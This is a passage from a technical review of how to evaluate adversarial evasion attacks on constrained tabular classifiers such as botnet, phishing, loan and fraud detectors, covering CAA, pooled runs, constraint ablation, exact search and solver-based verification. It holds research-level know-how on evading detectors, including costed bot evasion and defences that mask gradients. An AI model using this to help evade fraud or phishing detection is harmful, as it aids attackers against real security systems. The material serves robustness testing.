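This figure can't be higher than the lowest score from a single run, which can't be higher than the mean. For VIME on CTU, Simonetto and colleagues report a mean of 40.8% over five runs, with single runs between 32.2% and 45.0%. Pooling would therefore give at most 32.2%, and possibly far less. If each run had the same independent chance of breaking each record, only about 1.4% of the tested records would stay correctly classified after all five. The published scores don't show how much the runs overlapped in the records they broke.

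Pooling the results of existing runs requires no new runs. The accuracy tables in the main study use means, so they understate the combined success of the five runs.

Repeating a search with more random seeds cannot replace running it for longer. On the RLN botnet detector, an average run of 100 generations breaks 3.8% of the tested records. Even if five runs broke entirely different records, they would break 19% and leave a robust accuracy of 78.8%. A single run of 200 generations lowers robust accuracy to 24.1%. More seeds help most when each run breaks many records and the records differ between runs. If many records were broken in only one of the five runs, a sixth run will probably break new ones.

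### Removing constraints to find the obstacle

If robust accuracy stays close to clean accuracy through all these checks, a tester can remove some constraints and see whether the attack starts to work, which can show what is stopping it. The resulting scores don't measure the real model's security, because some of the successful records would be impossible.

Simonetto and colleagues did this for CTU, whose 360 rules fall into four groups. One equation requires two sums of sent packets to match, and another does the same for received packets. Each equation involves 90 features. Another 34 rules cap the bytes per packet, and the remaining 324 require one statistic for a port to be no larger than another. All runs used the default budget.

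| Rules enforced | CAPGD, RLN | CAPGD, STG | CAPGD, TabNet | CAPGD, TabTransformer | CAPGD, VIME | CAA, RLN | CAA, VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 94.0 | 40.8 |
| All but the sent equation | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 21.0 |
| All but the received equation | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 37.1 |
| All but the caps | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 40.8 |
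| All but the comparisons | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 2.4 |
| Sent equation only | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 91.6 | 2.8 |
| Received equation only | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 91.1 | 1.9 |
| Caps only | 75.3 | 95.3 | 31.4 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Comparisons only | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 92.7 | 19.0 |
| Half the comparisons | 94.9 | 95.3 | 84.5 | 95.3 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 8.3 |
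| A quarter of them | 93.4 | 95.3 | 59.9 | 95.3 | 37.8 | 87.1 | 2.5 |
| A tenth of them | 85.2 | 95.3 | 43.0 | 95.1 | 11.3 | 80.8 | 0.6 |

Removing one group of constraints never helps CAPGD, because either equation alone blocks it and the comparisons alone nearly do. Keeping one group at a time is more informative, since CAPGD starts to succeed when only the caps or only some of the comparisons remain.

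CAPGD probably fails on even a single equation because each gradient step changes many features at once and almost always makes the two sums unequal. MoEvA2 can leave those 90 features alone and change others, which would explain why CAA reduces VIME to 2.8% under the same rule. The tester could therefore run CAPGD again with every feature in the two equations frozen. At least 250 of the 432 changeable features would remain, and any valid result would also be valid in the original problem. Zeng and colleagues found on loan data that freezing features can raise the number of valid successes. The tester could also rewrite each equation with one changeable feature alone on the left, so that CAPGD's repair step can set its value. Either change could still break the comparisons, and neither has a published test on CTU.

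The study also shows that a short search can still overstate robustness after rules are removed. Removing rules only adds valid records, so worst-case robust accuracy cannot rise. The 1,000-generation search had already reduced RLN's accuracy to 0.0% under all 360 rules, so the worst case must be about zero in every row of the table. Yet RLN's robust accuracy under CAA ranges from 72.0% to 94.1% in those rows.

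STG's score stays at 95.3% in every row under both CAPGD and CAA. It also doesn't change with 1,000 generations, with 100 CAPGD iterations or at ε = 5. Simonetto and colleagues suggest that the number and complexity of CTU's constraints may explain why both attacks fail on STG and TabTransformer. This seems unlikely for STG, because its score stays the same under reduced constraint sets, while VIME's drops sharply under several of them. But the study has no run without any constraints, so the explanation can't be ruled out.

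STG selects its inputs through gates, and 324 of the 756 CTU features are fixed. If all the open gates belong to fixed features, no permitted change can affect the prediction, and 95.3% is the exact worst-case accuracy. A tester can check this by inspecting the trained gates. If some changeable features reach the network, its probabilities may be so close to 1 that neither attack can detect which changes help. The tester could then run the search on raw scores instead of probabilities, or test STG on records that fooled VIME and TabNet.

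TabTransformer looks similar at the default budget, but its accuracy falls to 94.3% when only the caps remain and to 86.5% at ε = 5 under all the rules, so at least some of its records are vulnerable to larger changes.

### A procedure and a stopping rule

A common way to choose a budget is to increase it until the results level off. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular models, chooses ε this way, using the value at which attack success first levels off. For CAA, ε should come from the security question, but the length of the search can be chosen by this method. The RLN botnet result shows that attack success can level off and then rise again as the search gets longer, so the rule should require a minimum search length and more than one increase without improvement.

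1. Add an archive to MoEvA2, or at least save the successes from every run.
2. Run CAPGD with 20 iterations at ε, ε/2 and ε/4, and pool the successes.
3. Run MoEvA2 on the survivors for 100 generations, then for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Use a new seed each time and attack only the records that are still unbroken.
4. After each run, note how many new records it broke and how close the remaining searches came to changing the prediction.
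5. Stop when two runs in a row have each broken fewer than 0.5% of the tested records, the last run had at least 1,000 generations, and the lowest probabilities have stopped falling.
6. Repeat the attack at a larger ε. If robust accuracy rises, find the fault in the search before relying on the score at the original limit.
7. If hardly any record has fallen, test the constraint groups one at a time and look for fixed inputs or extreme probabilities.

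The 0.5% threshold and the minimum of 1,000 generations are judgement calls. A tester with a small test set may prefer to wait for two runs that break nothing. For a botnet detector that resists every run, the five searches total 3,100 generations, which would take about 50 minutes on the study's machine. If time runs out before the rule is met, the report should give robust accuracy after each run and state that it was still falling.

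## How close CAA comes to the worst-case adversary

Simonetto and colleagues call CAA the most effective evasion attack on constrained tabular models and want every new defence to be tested against it as a minimum. A reader can easily take a CAA score to mean that hardly any valid adversarial examples are left once the attack has finished. They don't claim this outright, but they present at least one adversarially trained network for each dataset that mitigates CAA, and the limitations they list (running time, complex rules and incoherent constraints) leave out the vulnerable records that CAA misses.

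### What the overlap between attacks can support

In the main study's comparison, at least one of the three attacks broke 8,047 records, and CAPGD and MoEvA2 together broke 8,042 of them. This is a good reason to prefer CAA to any of the three alone, so it supports the "minimal test" claim. It can't support the stronger reading, because the count excludes records that all three attacks missed.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the catches are independent, the overlap between them indicates how many fish both missed. With CAPGD as attack A and MoEvA2 as attack B, the same estimate is

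vulnerable records ≈ |A| × |B| / |A ∩ B| = 6,732 × 7,562 / 6,252 ≈ 8,143

CAA would then have missed only about 100 records. This estimate is too low because the two attacks are not independent. Both do best on weak models and easy records, which increases their overlap. The RLN botnet detector shows how far off the estimate is. A search of 1,000 generations succeeded on practically every record there. If the study attacked all 407 or so botnet records in the test set, its five default runs missed at least 320 on this network alone.

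The published scores allow a firmer calculation. In each setting, the best available upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy that Simonetto and colleagues report for any attack or search length at the usual limit of 0.5. The table averages these bounds over the five networks for each dataset, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Dataset | CAA at default settings | Lowest published score | Difference |
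|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 27.6 | 16.8 | 10.8 |
| LCLD | 12.9 | 12.1 | 0.7 |
| CTU | 65.1 | 38.1 | 27.0 |
| WIDS | 45.2 | 41.6 | 3.6 |
| All 20 settings | 37.7 | 27.2 | 10.5 |

On average, a default CAA score overstates worst-case robust accuracy by at least 10.5 points. The median overstatement is just under 3 points, and two botnet networks (RLN and VIME) account for nearly two thirds of the total. More attacks could raise these figures, and an upper bound would require a method that can prove that no valid adversarial example exists.

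### Exact search on a grid

BF*, which Simonetto and colleagues left out of CAA, comes from research on provably optimal attacks. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats an attack as a search through a graph. Each node is a possible record, and each edge is a change the attacker can make, with a cost. The search needs no penalties for impossible records, because the tester leaves them out of the graph.

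One version of the search, called A*, always continues from the record with the lowest value of

cost so far + h(record)

where h estimates how much more the attacker must spend to change the prediction. If h never overestimates this, the first adversarial example that A* reaches is the cheapest in the graph. If even that one exceeds the attacker's budget, the graph contains no affordable adversarial example, and the tester has proved that the record is safe against the changes in the graph.

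For a linear model, h is easy to calculate as the L2 distance to the decision boundary, |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where f(x) is the model's raw score and w its weights. For a neural network, calculating h requires formal verification, which is the hard problem the tester was already trying to solve. Kulynych and colleagues also tried approximating a nonlinear model with a linear one at each point. On a support vector machine, every adversarial example they found this way had the lowest possible cost, but the method doesn't guarantee this because the approximation can overestimate h.

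They ran the exact search on 41 Twitter bots that a logistic regression had detected. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make a bot pass as human. The result is exact only for their graph, which divides each numerical feature into 20 ranges. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) warns that a coarse grid can miss cheaper examples between its points.

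CAA's L2 perturbation limit is also difficult to apply in the graph, where the cost of a path is the sum of its changes. Changing one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives a path cost of 0.7, although the new record is only 0.5 from the original. A tester could fix this by using squared changes as costs and letting each feature change only once. The path cost would then be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the square of the L2 distance.

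Equations are harder to handle, because each edge in the graph that Kireev and colleagues use changes only one feature. Reducing a loan from $10,000 to $9,500 also requires changing the instalment, and the graph excludes the invalid record between the two changes. The tester could reach the valid loan only by adding edges that change the amount and the instalment together. Kireev and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing features that don't depend on one another.

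The BF* runs in the main study had no guarantee, because Simonetto and colleagues stopped each search after at most 100 iterations. Ten numerical features with 150 bins each give 150¹⁰ combinations, or about 6 × 10²¹. When BF* failed on a record, it had examined only a tiny part of the graph, so its weak results provide little evidence of what an exhaustive search would find.

How much a shortened search loses depends on the problem. Kireev and colleagues compared an exact search with a greedy one, which keeps only the best record at each step. On TabNet, the greedy search's adversarial examples cost an average of only 3% more than the cheapest ones. Over all their models, the median example cost no more than the optimum, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the optimum and a few examples cost over 100 times as much. Those few examples affect a worst-case figure because a record is counted as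 robust if the search finds only an example the attacker can't afford. The attacker could change just three features of the transactions in this experiment.

A tester can use a problem of that size to check CAA. If all but three features are frozen and each of those three can take 150 values, a record has 3.4 million possible versions. The tester can discard the invalid and distant ones and run the model on the rest to learn whether any is an adversarial example. The tester can then run CAA on the same restricted problem and measure how often it succeeds on the records that have one. A high success rate wouldn't carry over to CTU, where the attacker can change 432 features, but a low rate would be a clear warning that CAA misses adversarial examples even in a small search space.

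### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Mixed-integer programming searches continuous and whole-number variables together, so it needs no grid. It suits networks built from ReLU units, which output y = max(0, a) for an input a. If a must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, these conditions describe the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ a − l·(1 − z), z = 0 or 1

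They force y = a when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. The tester encodes every unit this way, adds the feature constraints and the perturbation limit, and uses the solver to search for a record that the network misclassifies. The solver either finds one, proves none exists or runs out of time.

Only the survivors of CAA need this treatment. On the RLN network for phishing addresses, CAA leaves 108 of every 1,000 correctly classified. Suppose, as an invented example, that a solver breaks another 30 of them, proves 50 safe and times out on 28. Worst-case robust accuracy must then lie between 5.0% and 7.8%:

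share proved safe ≤ worst-case robust accuracy ≤ share not yet broken

CAA's score can supply only the right-hand side.

Most of the rules in the CAA datasets fit this method. All 30 relationships for the intensive-care data (WIDS) are linear. Seven of the 14 phishing rules are linear, and the others are if-then rules that need one or two extra on/off variables. The CTU cap on bytes divided by packets becomes linear when the tester multiplies both sides by the number of packets. The main study counts seven of the ten LCLD relationships as non-linear, but some of them simplify. A change of 0.5 is too small to switch the term of a loan, so if the lender also fixes the interest rate, the invented applicant's instalment is always about 3.32% of the loan amount, which is a linear rule.

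Network size is the main obstacle. The appendix of the main study describes a loan network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, so its program needs at most 112 on/off variables. *CaFA* attacks networks with five layers of 128 units, which need up to 640. In the worst case, each extra variable doubles the work. A unit needs no variable if its input can't change sign within the perturbation limit, so a small ε greatly reduces the number of variables. An ordinary solver should be able to handle the 112-unit network, but may leave many records undecided for the larger ones. TabTransformer and TabNet are harder still, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and the four conditions above can't express such products.

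Verification programs can handle larger networks by replacing the on/off choices with looser linear bounds, but this leaves more records undecided. Many of them accept only a simple region around the record, without relationships between features. A proof of safety over the whole region still holds when the tester adds the rules, since rules only remove candidates. But such proofs may be rare, because a verifier that ignored the rules could fail to certify records that no real attacker could exploit. On the Twitter data, Kulynych and colleagues found that the lowest-cost attack cost up to 26 times as much as a calculation without the domain's restrictions suggested, and up to 486 times as much when the attacker wanted the model to be at least 75% confident in the wrong answer.

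Tree models may be the best place to begin. Kireev and colleagues list an earlier attack by Kantchelian and colleagues that applies mixed-integer programming to tree ensembles. A tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold a value falls, so a grid built from the model's own thresholds preserves its predictions exactly, unlike a grid of 150 arbitrary bins. CAA also has the most room to improve here, since its direct search on the random forest for loans missed at least 17 of every 100 bad loans.

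### Rival attacks

*CaFA* also uses a solver, but gives it the rules without the classifier, so a failed attack proves nothing about the model.

The attack first mines rules from the training data. Each rule is a set of comparisons that should never all hold between two records, though up to 1% of the training data may violate it. A gradient attack called TabPGD then moves each numerical feature in proportion to its range, by at most one thirtieth of that range. It chooses new categories using gradients summed over the iterations, and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the record. An optional step freezes the least useful features one by one to reduce the number of changes. If the result breaks a mined rule, a solver frees at most half of the features and looks for values that satisfy all the rules. A binary search keeps the number of freed features small, because each correction may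 undo the misclassification.

The experiments used 10 to 13 features from each of three datasets: phishing, bank marketing and income. With an older kind of mined rule, TabPGD fooled the model with a valid record in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% for earlier attacks. The baselines came from the 2021 paper that introduced CPGD and MoEvA2 and from an older attack based on mined rules. They did not include CAPGD or the full CAA.

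The two attacks also search different regions. Switching a category in one-hot encoding changes a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1, which is a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, CAA can't make that change at its usual limit, but *CaFA* can. *CaFA* limits numerical features to much smaller changes than CAA does. Neither attack's score is therefore a bound on the other's, and a fair comparison would need the same rules and limit for both. Researchers also haven't settled on CAA as the only standard test. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses *CaFA* for its tabular attacks.

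Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, compared their method, CARDIFF, with CAPGD on LCLD. CARDIFF alternates between PGD steps and a repair stage, in which a diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from data) pushes the record towards satisfying six relationships between features. The last column below is the sum of the squared violations.

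| Attack | Robust accuracy | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CAPGD fooled the model more often, and CARDIFF came closer to obeying the rules. The table doesn't show how many records did both, and CAA counts only those as successes. The accuracy column probably includes invalid records, because plain PGD scores better than CPGD here even though PGD found no valid adversarial examples for loans in 2021. CAPGD's large violation is surprising for an attack that repairs equations at every step. Dogoulis and colleagues did not run MoEvA2 or the full CAA. CARDIFF needs rules with usable gradients, so it would work poorly on rules that change abruptly.

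A third group of attacks needs only the model's final decision. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran two of them, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, on a network-intrusion detector made of decision trees, which used two numerical and two categorical features. After each attack, they rounded whole-number features and restored one active category per categorical feature. With these corrections, HopSkipJump changed the prediction for 42.9% of 1,000 records and Boundary Attack for 9.4%. A2PM, a method that alters records according to patterns in the data, reached 89.2% in a fraction of a second. Without the corrections, HopSkipJump reached 81.8%, mostly by producing impossible records.

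Silva and colleagues did not enforce relationships between features or include an attack from CAA. They count a change of category as a distance of 2 and report typical distances of about 2 for Boundary Attack and A2PM and 4 for HopSkipJump. This suggests the attacks worked mainly by switching one or two categories, changes that CAA's usual distance limit would rule out.

None of the three studies tested the claim that CAA is the strongest published attack on the problem it was designed for, so none contradicts it. The most informative experiment would be to run each rival attack on the records that survive CAA, under the same rules and limit, and count the new successes.

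### Defences that could hide from both stages

The survivors in these experiments come from models that nobody designed to resist CAA specifically. Work on images suggests that a fixed set of attacks becomes less reliable once developers know what it contains. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences by writing a new attack for each, although the defences' inventors had already tried to do the same. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because each has to fit the defence. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who include CAA's developers, also call for attacks that account for the specific defence in their 2025 review of tabular attacks.

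Extreme probabilities can weaken both of CAA's stages, and a developer could create them deliberately by multiplying a network's raw scores by a huge constant. This changes neither the predictions nor the worst-case robust accuracy. But CAPGD's gradient then comes only from the penalties, and because these are zero at the original record, a search that starts there doesn't move.

The rescaling also changes which candidates survive in MoEvA2. Once every probability rounds to 0 or 1, the original record dominates every altered record that the model still classifies correctly, because the original has zero distance and zero penalty. Selection then removes the intermediate steps and favours copies of the original, so the search can succeed only if a single round of crossover and mutation happens to cross the decision boundary.

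The RLN loan network has a clean accuracy of 68.3% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under CAA. This trick could bring the robust accuracy much closer to 68.3% without making any loan harder to misclassify, so no fixed margin of error for CAA scores can hold for every model.

An attacker who knows the trick can easily defeat it by dividing the scores by the same constant or attacking the raw scores. If the defence rounds the probabilities instead, the attacker can use the unrounded values or calculate gradients through a smooth substitute. Examples made for an undefended copy of the network would also work, since the copy makes identical predictions. Against a different network, high-confidence examples work better. In the Twitter experiment, adversarial examples that barely crossed the boundary fooled two neural networks 49% and 38% of the time, while those with at least 75% confidence fooled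 them 84% and 95% of the time.

Attacks that use only the final decision ignore the probabilities, and results on the intrusion detector are some evidence that this helps. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes in the model's scores, broke none of the 1,000 records, while HopSkipJump broke many. Silva and colleagues don't explain ZOO's failure, but a tree's scores are flat between thresholds, much like those of the rescaled network.

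A developer can produce similar effects by accident. Training against a weak attack can leave a network with unhelpful gradients near the training records instead of moving its decision boundary away from them. This may have happened with the TabPFNv2 defence built with CAPGD, which resisted CAPGD but not the full CAA. A tester should therefore look at how a defence works before relying on its score, and write at least one attack aimed at that mechanism.

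### From the formal problem to real attackers

Even an exact solver would measure the model's robustness only against the attacker defined in the formal problem, who must stay within a fixed L2 distance, must satisfy a given list of rules and has full access to the model.

Kireev and colleagues argue that attacks on tabular data should be limited by their costs and gains rather than by distance. In their example, a fraudster raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000 or switches from an Android phone to an iPhone. What the change costs and earns matters more than whether anyone would notice it. They define the attacker's utility as the gain from a successful attack minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is high enough. On a TabNet fraud detector, their attack succeeded on almost every transaction they tested and made an average profit of $125.

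A cost model can also show that an attack is too expensive to carry out. Kulynych and colleagues priced changes to Twitter accounts at about $2 for a written tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. With only those changes, 70% of the detected bots could evade the classifier, at an average cost of $35.70 and a range from two cents to more than $280. An L2 limit would not distinguish a written tweet from a purchased like if both moved their features by the same amount.

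Robust accuracy also gives every record the same weight. Kireev and colleagues found on home-loan data that training a model to resist attacks up to a fixed cost could sometimes increase the attacker's profit. Such a defence may protect many small loans while leaving the most valuable ones exposed.

*CaFA* measures errors in the rules by their completeness, the share of real test records that satisfy them, and their soundness, the share of deliberately corrupted records that they reject. Low completeness makes a model look safer than it is, because the attack has to avoid records that could exist, and low soundness makes it look weaker. Anyone running CAA can estimate soundness by corrupting records to break relationships that an expert knows to be true.

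A record that satisfies every rule is still just a row of numbers, and a phisher needs a web page that produces those numbers and deceives visitors. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this step for their attack, *CaFA*, and could turn more of its examples than of earlier attacks' examples into real phishing pages. The CAA papers don't include such a test.

Full access to the model usually makes the formal attacker stronger than a real one. Most attackers can't read the gradients of a lender's model, and 10,000 queries about one application would probably attract attention. But real attackers may also have options that the formal problem rules out. For example, a fraudster who sees only approvals and refusals knows less than CAA's attacker, but can switch to a new phone, which CAA would reject as too large a change.
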